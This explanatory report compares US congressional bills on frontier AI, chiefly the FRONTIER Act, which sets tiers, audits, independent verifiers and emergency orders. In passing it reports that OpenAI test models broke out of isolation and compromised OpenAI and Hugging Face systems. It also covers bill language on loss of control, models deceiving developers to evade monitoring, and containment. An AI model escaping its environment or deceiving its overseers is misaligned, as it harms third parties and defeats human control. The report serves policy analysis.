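# Regulating the pace of AI development and regulating its deployment in the US Congress

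## What is the difference between regulating AI development and regulating deployment?

Rules on AI development govern how a company builds a model, while rules on deployment govern whether the company may release it, to whom, and what customers may do with it. Bills of both kinds are before the US Congress, along with several that combine the two. Most concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these bills.

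The distinction matters mainly because of speed. A developer that has to wait before selling a model can train the next one in the meantime, whereas having to wait before training mostly leaves it idle. But many duties that apply while a company is building a model have little effect on how fast it builds. It therefore helps to ask of any bill both when in a model's life it applies and how it affects the schedule.

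### One model, from plan to customers

A law can regulate AI development as early as the planning stage, when a large American developer has only a budget, a training objective and a reservation for many chips. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan U.S. House bill, would bar large developers from developing a frontier model until they had filed a statement with the Commerce Department listing their owners, offices and contacts. A stricter law could require a licence at this stage or cap the size of the planned training run.

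To define which development plans a law covers, most US bills use a compute threshold, an amount of computing used in training above which a legal duty applies. The FRONTIER Act sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, which would take a machine doing a billion billion calculations every second a little over three years. The threshold applies to total operations, including later training that the developer adds, so a model can start below it and then cross it. A developer can estimate compute in advance, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do, but compute may not track danger well. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that Congress can put a basic definition in the statute and let an agency update the details. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it.

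Training comes next. The model begins as a huge set of roughly random numbers, called weights. A program repeatedly feeds it text, code or images, compares its output with the correct output, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes weights in *Toward a Federal Framework* as the parameters that scale the signals passing between a network's artificial neurons, and so determine how an input becomes an output. After the first long run, the developer does shorter runs of fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a score guides the next adjustment. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so theft is a concern well before release. A law can require the developer to guard the weights during training. It can also impose the very different requirement of a halt between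 training runs.

During testing, which overlaps with training, the developer checks whether the model can do things like break into computers or help someone make a weapon. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced on September 1, 2026 that its Astra model had met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's own safety policy. This means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The policy called for stronger safeguards in response. OpenAI chose both the threshold and the consequence, but a law could set either one instead.

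Tests themselves can also do damage. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an internal cybersecurity evaluation of models with reduced safeguards. The models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test involved no customers, and a law that applied only from release would not have covered how OpenAI ran it.

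Developers use their models internally before releasing them, and sometimes without ever releasing them. This internal use includes AI research, which can mean helping to build a model's successor. It should count as a separate stage because problems arise there that testing misses. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model built to work alone for long stretches. The model failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. A law can cover this stage by requiring regular reports on the risks of internal use, as the FRONTIER Act would.

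The word "deployment" can mislead because its meaning varies between documents. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI divides a model's life into research, "internal deployment" and "external deployment". Under the FRONTIER Act, what OpenAI calls internal deployment does not count as deployment.

Release takes two main forms. Usually the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls and lets customers send requests to them, so it can watch for abuse, change the model or cut someone off. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify, and it can't recall the copies. A law can treat publication of the weights as a separate event. Under the FRONTIER Act, it is one of the changes that can require a developer to publish a new report, even if the model has been on sale for months.

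After a model is released, the law can apply to more parties, including inference providers, which host and run models, deployers, which serve models or applications built on them, and end users. Consumer protection and privacy law can apply to all of this activity. The government can also restrict access to a model after its release. In June 2026, the White House used export control law to order Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Mythos and Fable 5. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, Anthropic responded by shutting off access for all users to avoid risking a violation.

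The line between development and deployment is not always clear. American Action Forum, a policy institute, points out that frontier models keep changing after release, through fine-tuning, updates and integration into other products, which makes it hard to say where development ends. For example, a medical software firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model on clinical notes could be seen as deploying someone else's model or developing its own. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft posted by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, defines whoever fine-tunes a model as the developer of the fine-tuned version. The firm would therefore be a developer, but its product could be in development and deployment at the same time.

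### What counts as deploying

The FRONTIER Act defines "deploy" as meaning to "make a frontier model available" in commerce "to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition excludes access that a developer gives a third party "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating such model".

The definition excludes internal use because it refers to a "third party." Under this definition, a developer could run a model across its whole company for a year without deploying it. The bill still covers internal use, but only because it mentions it explicitly. A bill that regulated only "deployment" in this sense would not cover it.

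The exception for developing and evaluating lets outsiders test a model before the developer has to report the results. By the time a developer deploys a new frontier model, it must have published a report that gives the results of its risk assessments and the extent to which outsiders took part in them. If giving the model to an outside tester counted as deployment, the developer would have to publish the report before the tester had found anything to put in it. Developers would also have a reason to keep outsiders away for as long as possible, which is roughly the opposite of what the sponsors want. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring, under protocols that include a secure on-site environment. The exception protects this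 kind of access, as well as access for contractors who help with training.

Lawyers would argue over the word "primary". Suppose a developer gives fifty companies early access to a model, and they use it for their ordinary business while reporting its faults. That looks more like deployment than evaluation, but the text doesn't settle the question.

Legislative definitions of deployment vary. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, also refers to making a model available "to a third party". The Great American AI Act, which has the same lead sponsors as the FRONTIER Act, omits both the third-party requirement and the exception from the definition it uses for state law. It defines deploying a model as making it available for "use, copying, or combination with other software". Read literally, that could include giving access to a developer's own staff or to a tester.

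### Three ways a law can affect pace

The most obvious way to regulate the pace of AI development is to limit it directly, with a pause or a cap. No federal statute requires either. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed that the company had voluntarily paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, while staff hardened the research environments and extended monitoring. A law could require every developer to pause for two weeks, or to keep training runs below a certain size. The FRONTIER Act includes a narrow power of this type, an emergency order that could suspend work on a particular model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

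A law can also let a developer take the next step only if it meets a condition. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued in September 2026 that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Under such a rule, a developer with its evidence ready would lose little time, and one without that evidence would have to stop until it could produce it. The delay therefore depends on who decides whether the developer has met the condition and on how hard it is to meet, since an impossible standard would amount to a ban.

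A rule's effect on the pace of development depends partly on which step it delays. CSIS recounts that after Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026, the White House considered a review process for powerful models. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of models being "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". The order issued in June made the process voluntary. A mandatory review before release would have let a developer keep training its next model while it waited, whereas a condition on training would delay that next model.

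Finally, a law can slow work incidentally, by using up staff and money. The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework, and to give the auditor access to records, systems and personnel. Answering the auditor's questions would take hours that engineers might otherwise spend on the model. But the bill would not require a developer to hold up a training run for the audit. The requirement applies only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and one audit a year would probably slow them only slightly.

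The line between a pause and a condition blurs in practice. Alongside its two-week pause, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models were aligned, meaning that they behave as their developers intend. The hold and the pause look alike from outside because in both cases a run isn't happening, but the hold is closer to a condition because it lasts until someone judges the evidence sufficient, rather than for a couple of weeks.

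A rule on development need not limit its speed. If someone steals a frontier model's weights during training, the FRONTIER Act would require the developer to report the theft within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. This duty applies to development but takes almost no training time. The bill's registration requirement is formally a condition on development, since a large developer may not develop a frontier model without a registration statement. But the statement covers who owns the company and whom to contact, not how capable or safe the model is, and the bill provides no ground for rejecting a complete filing. A company that completes the form and pays the fee can therefore continue development without slowing down.

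Deployment rules can also slow development, even if they don't mention training. A long enough required wait before release would reduce the revenue that pays for the next model. Still, OpenAI's policy proposals separate the two subjects, with transparency and pre-deployment evaluations under one heading and "pacing the frontier" under another. The detailed proposals on pacing are still to come.

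### How a proposal becomes law

The Great American AI Act is a discussion draft, a text that members of Congress circulate before they formally propose anything, while the FRONTIER Act has been introduced as a bill. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes the June draft as a way to solicit feedback. Obernolte is a California Republican and Trahan a Massachusetts Democrat. On July 23, they and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it the same day to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. A committee can hold hearings on a bill, rewrite it, send it to the full House, or take no action, as happens with most bills. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in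 January 2027 expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

To become law, a bill must pass the House and the Senate with identical wording. The House decides by simple majority. In the Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 votes, so 41 senators can block a bill. *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?* (Greene, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 seats from January, so they will need at least four Republicans to end debate. Budget bills can pass with a simple majority, but their contents are strictly limited, and a safety rule for AI developers would be a poor fit. The president then signs or vetoes the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, and *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026) notes that President Trump keeps the veto power until January 2029.

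A federal law may also displace state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. California and New York already have laws on frontier models, so Congress has to decide what happens to them under a federal bill. The June draft distinguished between development and deployment. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models, but let them keep their power over anything that happens "upon or after" deployment. The FRONTIER Act instead lists the subjects that states could no longer regulate, which are transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, all as they relate to catastrophic risk.

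## What would the FRONTIER Act require of developers?

The FRONTIER Act would require every developer of a frontier model to report serious incidents and publish information about the models it releases. Larger developers would also have to register, publish a safety framework and hire an auditor, and the largest would need a licensed outside body to judge whether their precautions are good enough. No developer would need the government's approval to train or release a model, but the Commerce Secretary could order a developer to stop work on a particular model in an emergency. This power is the closest the bill comes to limiting the pace of development.

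### From the June draft to the July bill

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June. A release from Trahan's office, carried by Capitol Releases, describes the bill as an update of the draft's "Commerce-focused portions", which the sponsors reworked over seven weeks of feedback. The bill keeps much of the draft's vocabulary, including "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "independent verification organization", which Obernolte's office listed in its *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft.

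The draft was much broader. Its table of contents includes international AI coalitions, a national research resource, liquid cooling and research security, none of which is in the bill. The draft's opening subtitle also dealt with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests AI models. The bill doesn't mention the center. It creates a new position, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to write the regulations and receive the reports. The sponsors also narrowed the draft's effect on state law and left out its whistleblower protections, an omission that critics quickly noticed.

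*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), a release from Obernolte's office, describes the bill as part of the broader Great American AI Act framework, so the parts the sponsors left out may return in separate bills. Opinions of the draft were mixed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation considered the July bill better than the draft, as the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* indicates.

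### Three tiers of developer

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier carries the duties of the ones below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Incident reports; a transparency report when deploying a new or substantially modified model |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published safety framework; annual audit; registration; regular reports on the risks of internal use |
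| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Ongoing assessment by an independent verification organization |

The dollar amounts are totals for a company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months, so a company could meet the $5 billion revenue test by averaging about $1.7 billion a year.

A developer has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a tier. If a laboratory with no affiliates raised $20 billion from investors, spent it all on frontier models and sold nothing, it would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a framework, hire an auditor or report on the risks of internal use. If it never released a model, it wouldn't have to produce a transparency report either. Outsiders have especially little information about a company that keeps its most capable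 models to itself, so this gap seems worth closing.

One of the two main duties of developers in the lowest tier is to publish a transparency report, which covers a model's intended uses and restrictions and its risk assessments. These are the assessments made under a framework, which only large developers need, so a smaller developer might have few results to include. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details from the public version if it explains the redactions and sends the Under Secretary a full copy.

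Developers would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", even if they have never released the model involved. The term covers stolen weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of the model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but not deception during a test designed to provoke it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement. The bill does not define "loss of control", so the term could cover both an agent that keeps running for ten seconds after being told to stop and one that copies itself to another company's servers.

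A large developer's main obligation would be to publish and follow a framework describing its risk thresholds, how it tests models against them, how it protects weights and how it responds to incidents. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the framework by regulation. Breaking a commitment in the framework, which would now be embarrassing, would become a violation of federal law. The developer could loosen its rules if they still met the federal minimum and it published a justification within 30 days of any significant change.

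The framework must cover how the developer uses its risk assessments to decide whether to deploy a model and whether to use it internally. The Act does not require it to cover decisions about starting or continuing training, so a developer could comply with a framework that gives no reason to stop a training run. A regulation might add this requirement, since the Act sets only the framework's minimum contents.

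### The auditor and the verification organization

The bill provides for two outside checks. An auditor checks whether a large developer follows its own framework. An independent verification organization (IVO) assesses whether a very large developer's framework, governance, monitoring and precautions reduce catastrophic risk enough. A very large developer with a weak framework could therefore follow it fully, pass its audit and still get a bad report from its IVO.

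To get a license, an IVO would have to show the Under Secretary that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan setting out its tests and methods. A developer would then hire a licensed IVO and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate the findings before the government saw them. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it will respond to any recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven days to assess whether that response is adequate. The developer would also have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

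This process does not require developers to get the IVO's approval before a training run or a release. The bill penalizes failures such as refusing access or not filing a response, but it has no express penalty for rejecting the IVO's advice. The Under Secretary's regulations must address "circumstances mandating corrective action", which could give the recommendations more force. Otherwise, the pressure on developers to follow them comes from publicity and from what officials do with a bad report. If the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary, who can then consider an emergency order.

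Fathom, a group that backs independent verification, supports the bill because it would help build a competitive market of verifiers. OpenAI also supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Specialists in such a market can update their tests faster than an agency can rewrite a regulation. The worry is that developers choose their own IVOs. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly chose the agencies that rated their securities, and lenient ratings helped those agencies win business.

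The bill tries to counter this by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's license if models it verified turn out to fall short, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on the market and on how independent the IVOs are. Lawsuits would do little to discipline IVOs, since the bill gives them immunity from claims over catastrophic harm except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Without some protection of this kind, perhaps few firms would take the work, given how large the damages from a mistake could be.

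### What counts as acceptable mitigation

An IVO would have to judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each.

Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $20 billion, and without safeguards it has a 5% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is 5% of $1 trillion, or $50 billion, so the model fails. If safeguards cut the chance to 1%, the expected harm falls to $10 billion and the model passes.

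The model in the example passes with a 1% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, which many people would not call acceptable. The test sets no fixed limit on risk, so a model with twice the benefits could carry twice the risk. The test also compares totals, so it doesn't require every sensible precaution. In the example, another $10 million of work that halved the remaining risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, but the developer could skip it because the model already passes. In an ordinary negligence case, a court would usually give considerable weight to a company's failure to take a cheap precaution.

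A stricter rule that a model must pose no catastrophic risk could exclude almost any highly capable model, including one that finds software flaws so that defenders can fix them. Weighing benefits against risks lets an assessor approve that model if its benefits are large enough. But someone has to estimate both, and nobody has good data on the probability of an unprecedented disaster. A small change in that probability would reverse the result in the example. The bill also doesn't specify how to value a death, or whether the developer's own profits count as benefits when strangers bear the risk. In practice, the Under Secretary would probably decide much of what "acceptable" means when licensing IVOs, because every IVO's methods must pass that review.

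### How an emergency order would work

Section 8 of the bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike the IVO requirement, this power applies to developers in all three tiers. An order can be partial, for example by blocking access for certain users or allowing work to continue only with specified security measures.

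The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm, so "imminent" seems to describe the risk and not the harm. If a model can already give useful help to someone building a biological weapon, the risk is arguably present today even if no attack is coming. This reading would let the Secretary act against a model long before anything had gone wrong, but a developer would argue that it makes "imminent" nearly meaningless.

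The process starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if there is no time. The order takes effect when the developer receives it. It must describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the order.

The developer then has 10 days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from receiving the application to hold one and decide. The Secretary has the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order, and must share the information behind it. But the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary appoints, also runs the hearing, so it is more a chance to correct a factual mistake than an appeal to a neutral judge.

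A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force, with a written finding of the facts and reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing the risk, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. A final order lasts 90 days.

For example, if the Secretary served a provisional order on June 1, the developer would have until June 11 to request a hearing. If it requested a hearing on the last day, the Secretary would have until July 11 to decide. The provisional order would expire on July 16, so the Secretary would need to issue a final order by then. A final order issued that day would run to October 14.

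The Secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. The bill sets no limit on the number of renewals, so a temporary order could last for years if the danger persisted. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets its conditions or the imminent risk has passed, and must respond within 14 days to a request to lift it. If a provisional order lapses before a final one replaces it, the Secretary can't start again on the same facts.

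Except on constitutional grounds, a developer can't challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary has issued a final one. It can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must handle the case quickly, and appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The court can set aside a final order that is arbitrary, capricious or unlawful. Under that standard, judges check whether the Secretary had a reasonable basis for the decision, and generally don't decide for themselves how dangerous the model is. The order stays in force during the lawsuit unless the court suspends it.

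A developer could not easily evade an order by changing the model. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers versions that the developer makes by fine-tuning or otherwise modifying the weights, and any later model that the developer trains in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs.

Section 8 is also written to be the only way for the federal government, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block any restriction imposed on those grounds without following the section's procedure. This might have mattered in June 2026, when the White House used export control law against two Anthropic models. But the rule depends on the government's reason for acting, so officials who cited an ordinary export control concern could argue that Section 8 did not apply. A court would then have to decide whether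 catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

### A company that never releases its model

Consider a company with $60 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in AI development spending over the past three years. It trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses it only internally. The company is a large frontier developer, but it doesn't need an IVO because it isn't a very large one. To become one, it would need more than 80 times its revenue and over eight times its spending.

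If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, the Under Secretary would have until late December to set up the reporting channels and issue minimum requirements for frameworks. The company would then have to report any critical safety incident within 72 hours. Every three months, it would also have to send a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of the model, unless it agreed on a different schedule with the Under Secretary. By July 1, 2028, it would need a published framework, an auditor and a registration statement. It would need a transparency report only if it deployed the model.

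A company would not need permission to train a frontier model. It would become a large frontier developer only after it had started training one, and it would then have at least 90 days to register. A new developer could therefore start its first frontier training run, and perhaps finish it, before it had to register.

Suppose the company goes 30 days past the deadline without publishing a framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day, so it could owe up to $30 million. This is half of its revenue over three years but only 2.5% of what it spent on AI. If it also failed to hire an auditor for those 30 days, that could count as a separate violation and double the total. The penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day, or $300,000 over the same period.

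Defying an emergency order for 30 days could cost the company up to $300 million, at $10 million a day, which is a quarter of its AI spending and five times its revenue. Anyone who willfully violated the order, including an executive who directed the violation, could also face up to 10 years in prison. The fines are probably large enough for this company to take seriously, but a much larger developer might find $1 million a day manageable. Even a company at the $5 billion revenue threshold takes in about $4.6 million a day.

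### Does the bill cover a model that is still in training?

The bill is clearly meant to cover development, but its definitions fit finished models better. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and a "foundation model" as a model that a company makes available or uses in commerce. A half-trained model that nobody has used may meet neither condition.

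Other provisions suggest that the bill also covers models still in development. A company becomes a frontier developer when it has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, the registration requirement applies to developing one "in whole or in part", and an emergency order can suspend development. This wording would have very little effect if the bill covered only finished models, and courts usually try to avoid readings that leave parts of a statute with no effect.

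The bill therefore probably covers a model that has passed 10^26 operations and is still undergoing reinforcement learning, particularly if staff are already using it. It is less certain whether the bill covers a model before that point. The company in the example plans to use 2 × 10^26 operations, so its model would be below the threshold for the first half of training. If a test in that period revealed something alarming, the company could argue that the Secretary had no power to issue an order because the model was not yet a frontier model. The government would reply that the company had already "initiated" the training of one. Congress could settle the matter by covering any model that a developer intends to train past the threshold.

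The bill is similarly unclear about companies that modify other people's models, because the original training run counts toward the total. A small firm that makes a minor change to an open-weight frontier model might find that it has become a frontier developer with incident-reporting duties, or it might argue that it hasn't because it contributed only a tiny fraction of the total.

### Thresholds, investigations, whistleblowers and money

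As with the compute threshold, the Under Secretary could raise the revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. This protects smaller companies from an agency that keeps expanding its reach, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office describes the rulemaking power as "narrow". But the restriction is hard to reconcile with the criteria in the same section, which require thresholds that capture the developers whose activities pose catastrophic risk, taking account of progress in algorithms and hardware. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given ability, a developer could match a model at today's threshold with 5 × 10^25 operations and fall outside the bill, and only Congress could change that. As training gets more efficient, the restriction would leave more capable models outside the bill.

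The bill also gives the Under Secretary no general power to investigate, and it doesn't provide for subpoenas, inspections or compelled testimony. It relies on outsiders instead, which partly answers the objection for the largest companies. An IVO gets broad access, and the Under Secretary can see its unredacted report and supporting materials and can order an extra assessment after an incident. The $60 million company has no IVO, so these checks don't cover it. Its auditor checks compliance with its framework, and most of what the government knows about its risks would come from the company itself. The Attorney General could sue and seek documents through the court, but would first need enough evidence to bring a case.

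Employees may be the only people with both the knowledge and a reason to report a problem. ARI objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue to report violations. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill creates a confidential channel for reporting critical safety incidents, open to any "member of the public", and that an employee could presumably use it, but would have no protection from being fired afterward. The bill's text supports both criticisms. The channel is for incidents, so it doesn't clearly cover a report that the company is ignoring its own framework. The Under Secretary must also review incident reports from developers, but doesn't have to review those from the public.

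The June draft had included protections against retaliation which, according to the blog post, covered the whole industry, had no expiry date and could not be waived by employees. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains why ordinary law may not be enough. It describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That year, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them weren't illegal. The FRONTIER Act would make some of that conduct illegal, which might bring more disclosures under existing protections, but employees would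 have to work out which disclosures were covered.

The bill provides no money for the new office either. Registration fees would cover only the cost of registration. The office would have 180 days to write rules on frameworks, IVO licensing and model modifications, and would then have to review IVO applications and incident reports. Congress often creates a program in one law and funds it in another, so the omission isn't unusual. But a shortage of staff could postpone the bill's most demanding requirement, perhaps indefinitely. Very large developers have a year to retain an IVO, and for companies already in that tier the year starts only when the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with capacity to take on the work.

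### Proposed changes since July

Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's original sponsors, wants to add requirements on containment, meaning measures that keep a model inside the computing environment its developer intended. Kelley (2026) reported in August, in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, that Subramanyam was seeking the change because OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Subramanyam also wanted a committee to hold a September markup, a session where members amend a bill and vote on whether to advance it.

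The July text has a gap on containment. The framework must explain how a developer protects its weights from unauthorized modification or transfer. This covers theft, and probably a model copying its own weights to an outside server. It doesn't clearly cover a model that breaks into someone else's computers over a network while its weights stay in place. The developer might have to report such a break-in as a loss of control, but only afterward. A containment rule would require precautions while the developer was still building and testing the model. It could also affect the pace of development if a developer had to finish securing its test environment before continuing, though how much would depend on the rule's wording.

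On September 16, ten House members, including Trahan and Obernolte, wrote to House leaders to demand urgent action on AI legislation. In the letter, described in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), they called the recent incidents "warning shots". The passages that Trahan's office quoted refer to bipartisan bills ready for committees to consider, but do not name the FRONTIER Act.

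On November 19, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said, in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, that the full text would follow. The thresholds, deadlines and penalties described here come from the version introduced in July, and any of them could change. H.R. 9925 expires with the current Congress in January, so the updated text may matter most as the starting point for a new bill.

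## Which other bills would require testing, precautions or a means of shutdown?

The main alternatives to the FRONTIER Act would have the government itself test frontier models, require companies to be able to shut their models down, or let officials block a release. Most would apply when a developer wants to release a model, or after something has gone wrong with one. Apart from an outright ban, only the SAFE AI Act would let officials limit how fast a developer's models improve.

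### Federal testing under S. 2938

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) is the oldest of these bills. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it on September 29, 2025. It would require developers to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy, which already has staff and facilities for classified work because it oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories.

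The bill covers any developer of a system trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of the developer's revenue or spending. The company in the earlier example, which took in $60 million over three years and never releases its model, would have the same duties as Google. The definition of a developer includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run", so coverage begins before training does. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by resolution.

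On request, a developer would have to give the Secretary whatever the program needs, which can include the model's code, training data and weights. Testers with the skills of "sophisticated malicious actors" would then try to get around the model's safeguards. The aim is to estimate how likely the system is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident", such as a loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, or an attempt to deceive its operators. Such incidents also include significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. It is hard to see how a laboratory would test a model's effect on wages, though it can check whether the model will help design a pathogen.

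A developer that refused to take part would be barred from releasing its model but could keep training it and using it internally. Section 4 prohibits anyone from deploying a covered system unless they are participating and have handed over what the Secretary asked for. The bill defines deployment as providing access "outside the custody of the developer", including by publishing an open-source system. Refusing would break the law and incur a fine even if the developer released nothing, but the bill gives no official the power to halt the training run.

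That fine is at least $1 million a day. For the company in the example, 60 days of refusal would cost at least $60 million, its entire revenue for three years. A much larger developer might again be able to afford the minimum, but the bill sets no maximum. It also doesn't specify who would impose the fine or how they would decide to go above the minimum.

The bill sets no safety criteria for release, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that a system would have to meet the bill's "required safety criteria" before entering commerce. The program would give the developer a formal report on the risks it found, and the developer could then release the model immediately, however serious those risks were. The developer might not even have to wait for the report, because the bill only requires it to take part in the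 program before release and doesn't say when it has done enough to count as taking part.

In practice the program would probably have more influence than that suggests. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a commentary published soon after the bill's introduction, argued that the duty to supply information, backed by a penalty, made the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would become an active one. The bill's vagueness about participation supports this, since an official could delay a release without ever refusing it by continuing to ask for more material. A company that released a model after federal officials had reported that it was dangerous would also be in a poor position if someone later sued. The commentary also notes that the bill provides no new funding, which would make slow testing more likely.

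S. 2938 leaves the harder questions about development to Congress, which would have to pass another law to adopt any of the measures proposed under the bill. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary must send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, based on the test results and updated every year. The plan must recommend licensing requirements and outline ways to monitor AI hardware continuously. The program must also develop options for "preventing or managing the development of artificial superintelligence", and the bill names nationalization as one possibility. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bar on release would presumably end too, because it depends on taking part in the program.

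The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Almost a year later, its sponsors were still asking congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). They argued in a letter that hacking by groups of AI agents had removed any doubt about the danger, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Like all bills in this Congress, S. 2938 expires in January.

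### An off switch under the AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require certain companies to be able to stop their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. It has no testing program and no safety standard that a model must meet. Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, the same day the much longer FRONTIER Act was introduced.

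It covers a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates a model that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, or a system that includes one.
- It offers that technology to third parties through a hosted service or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The bill would therefore not cover a laboratory that kept its models for internal use, however capable they were. It would also not cover a company in its first months of selling its first product, because the revenue test is based on the past year's revenue.

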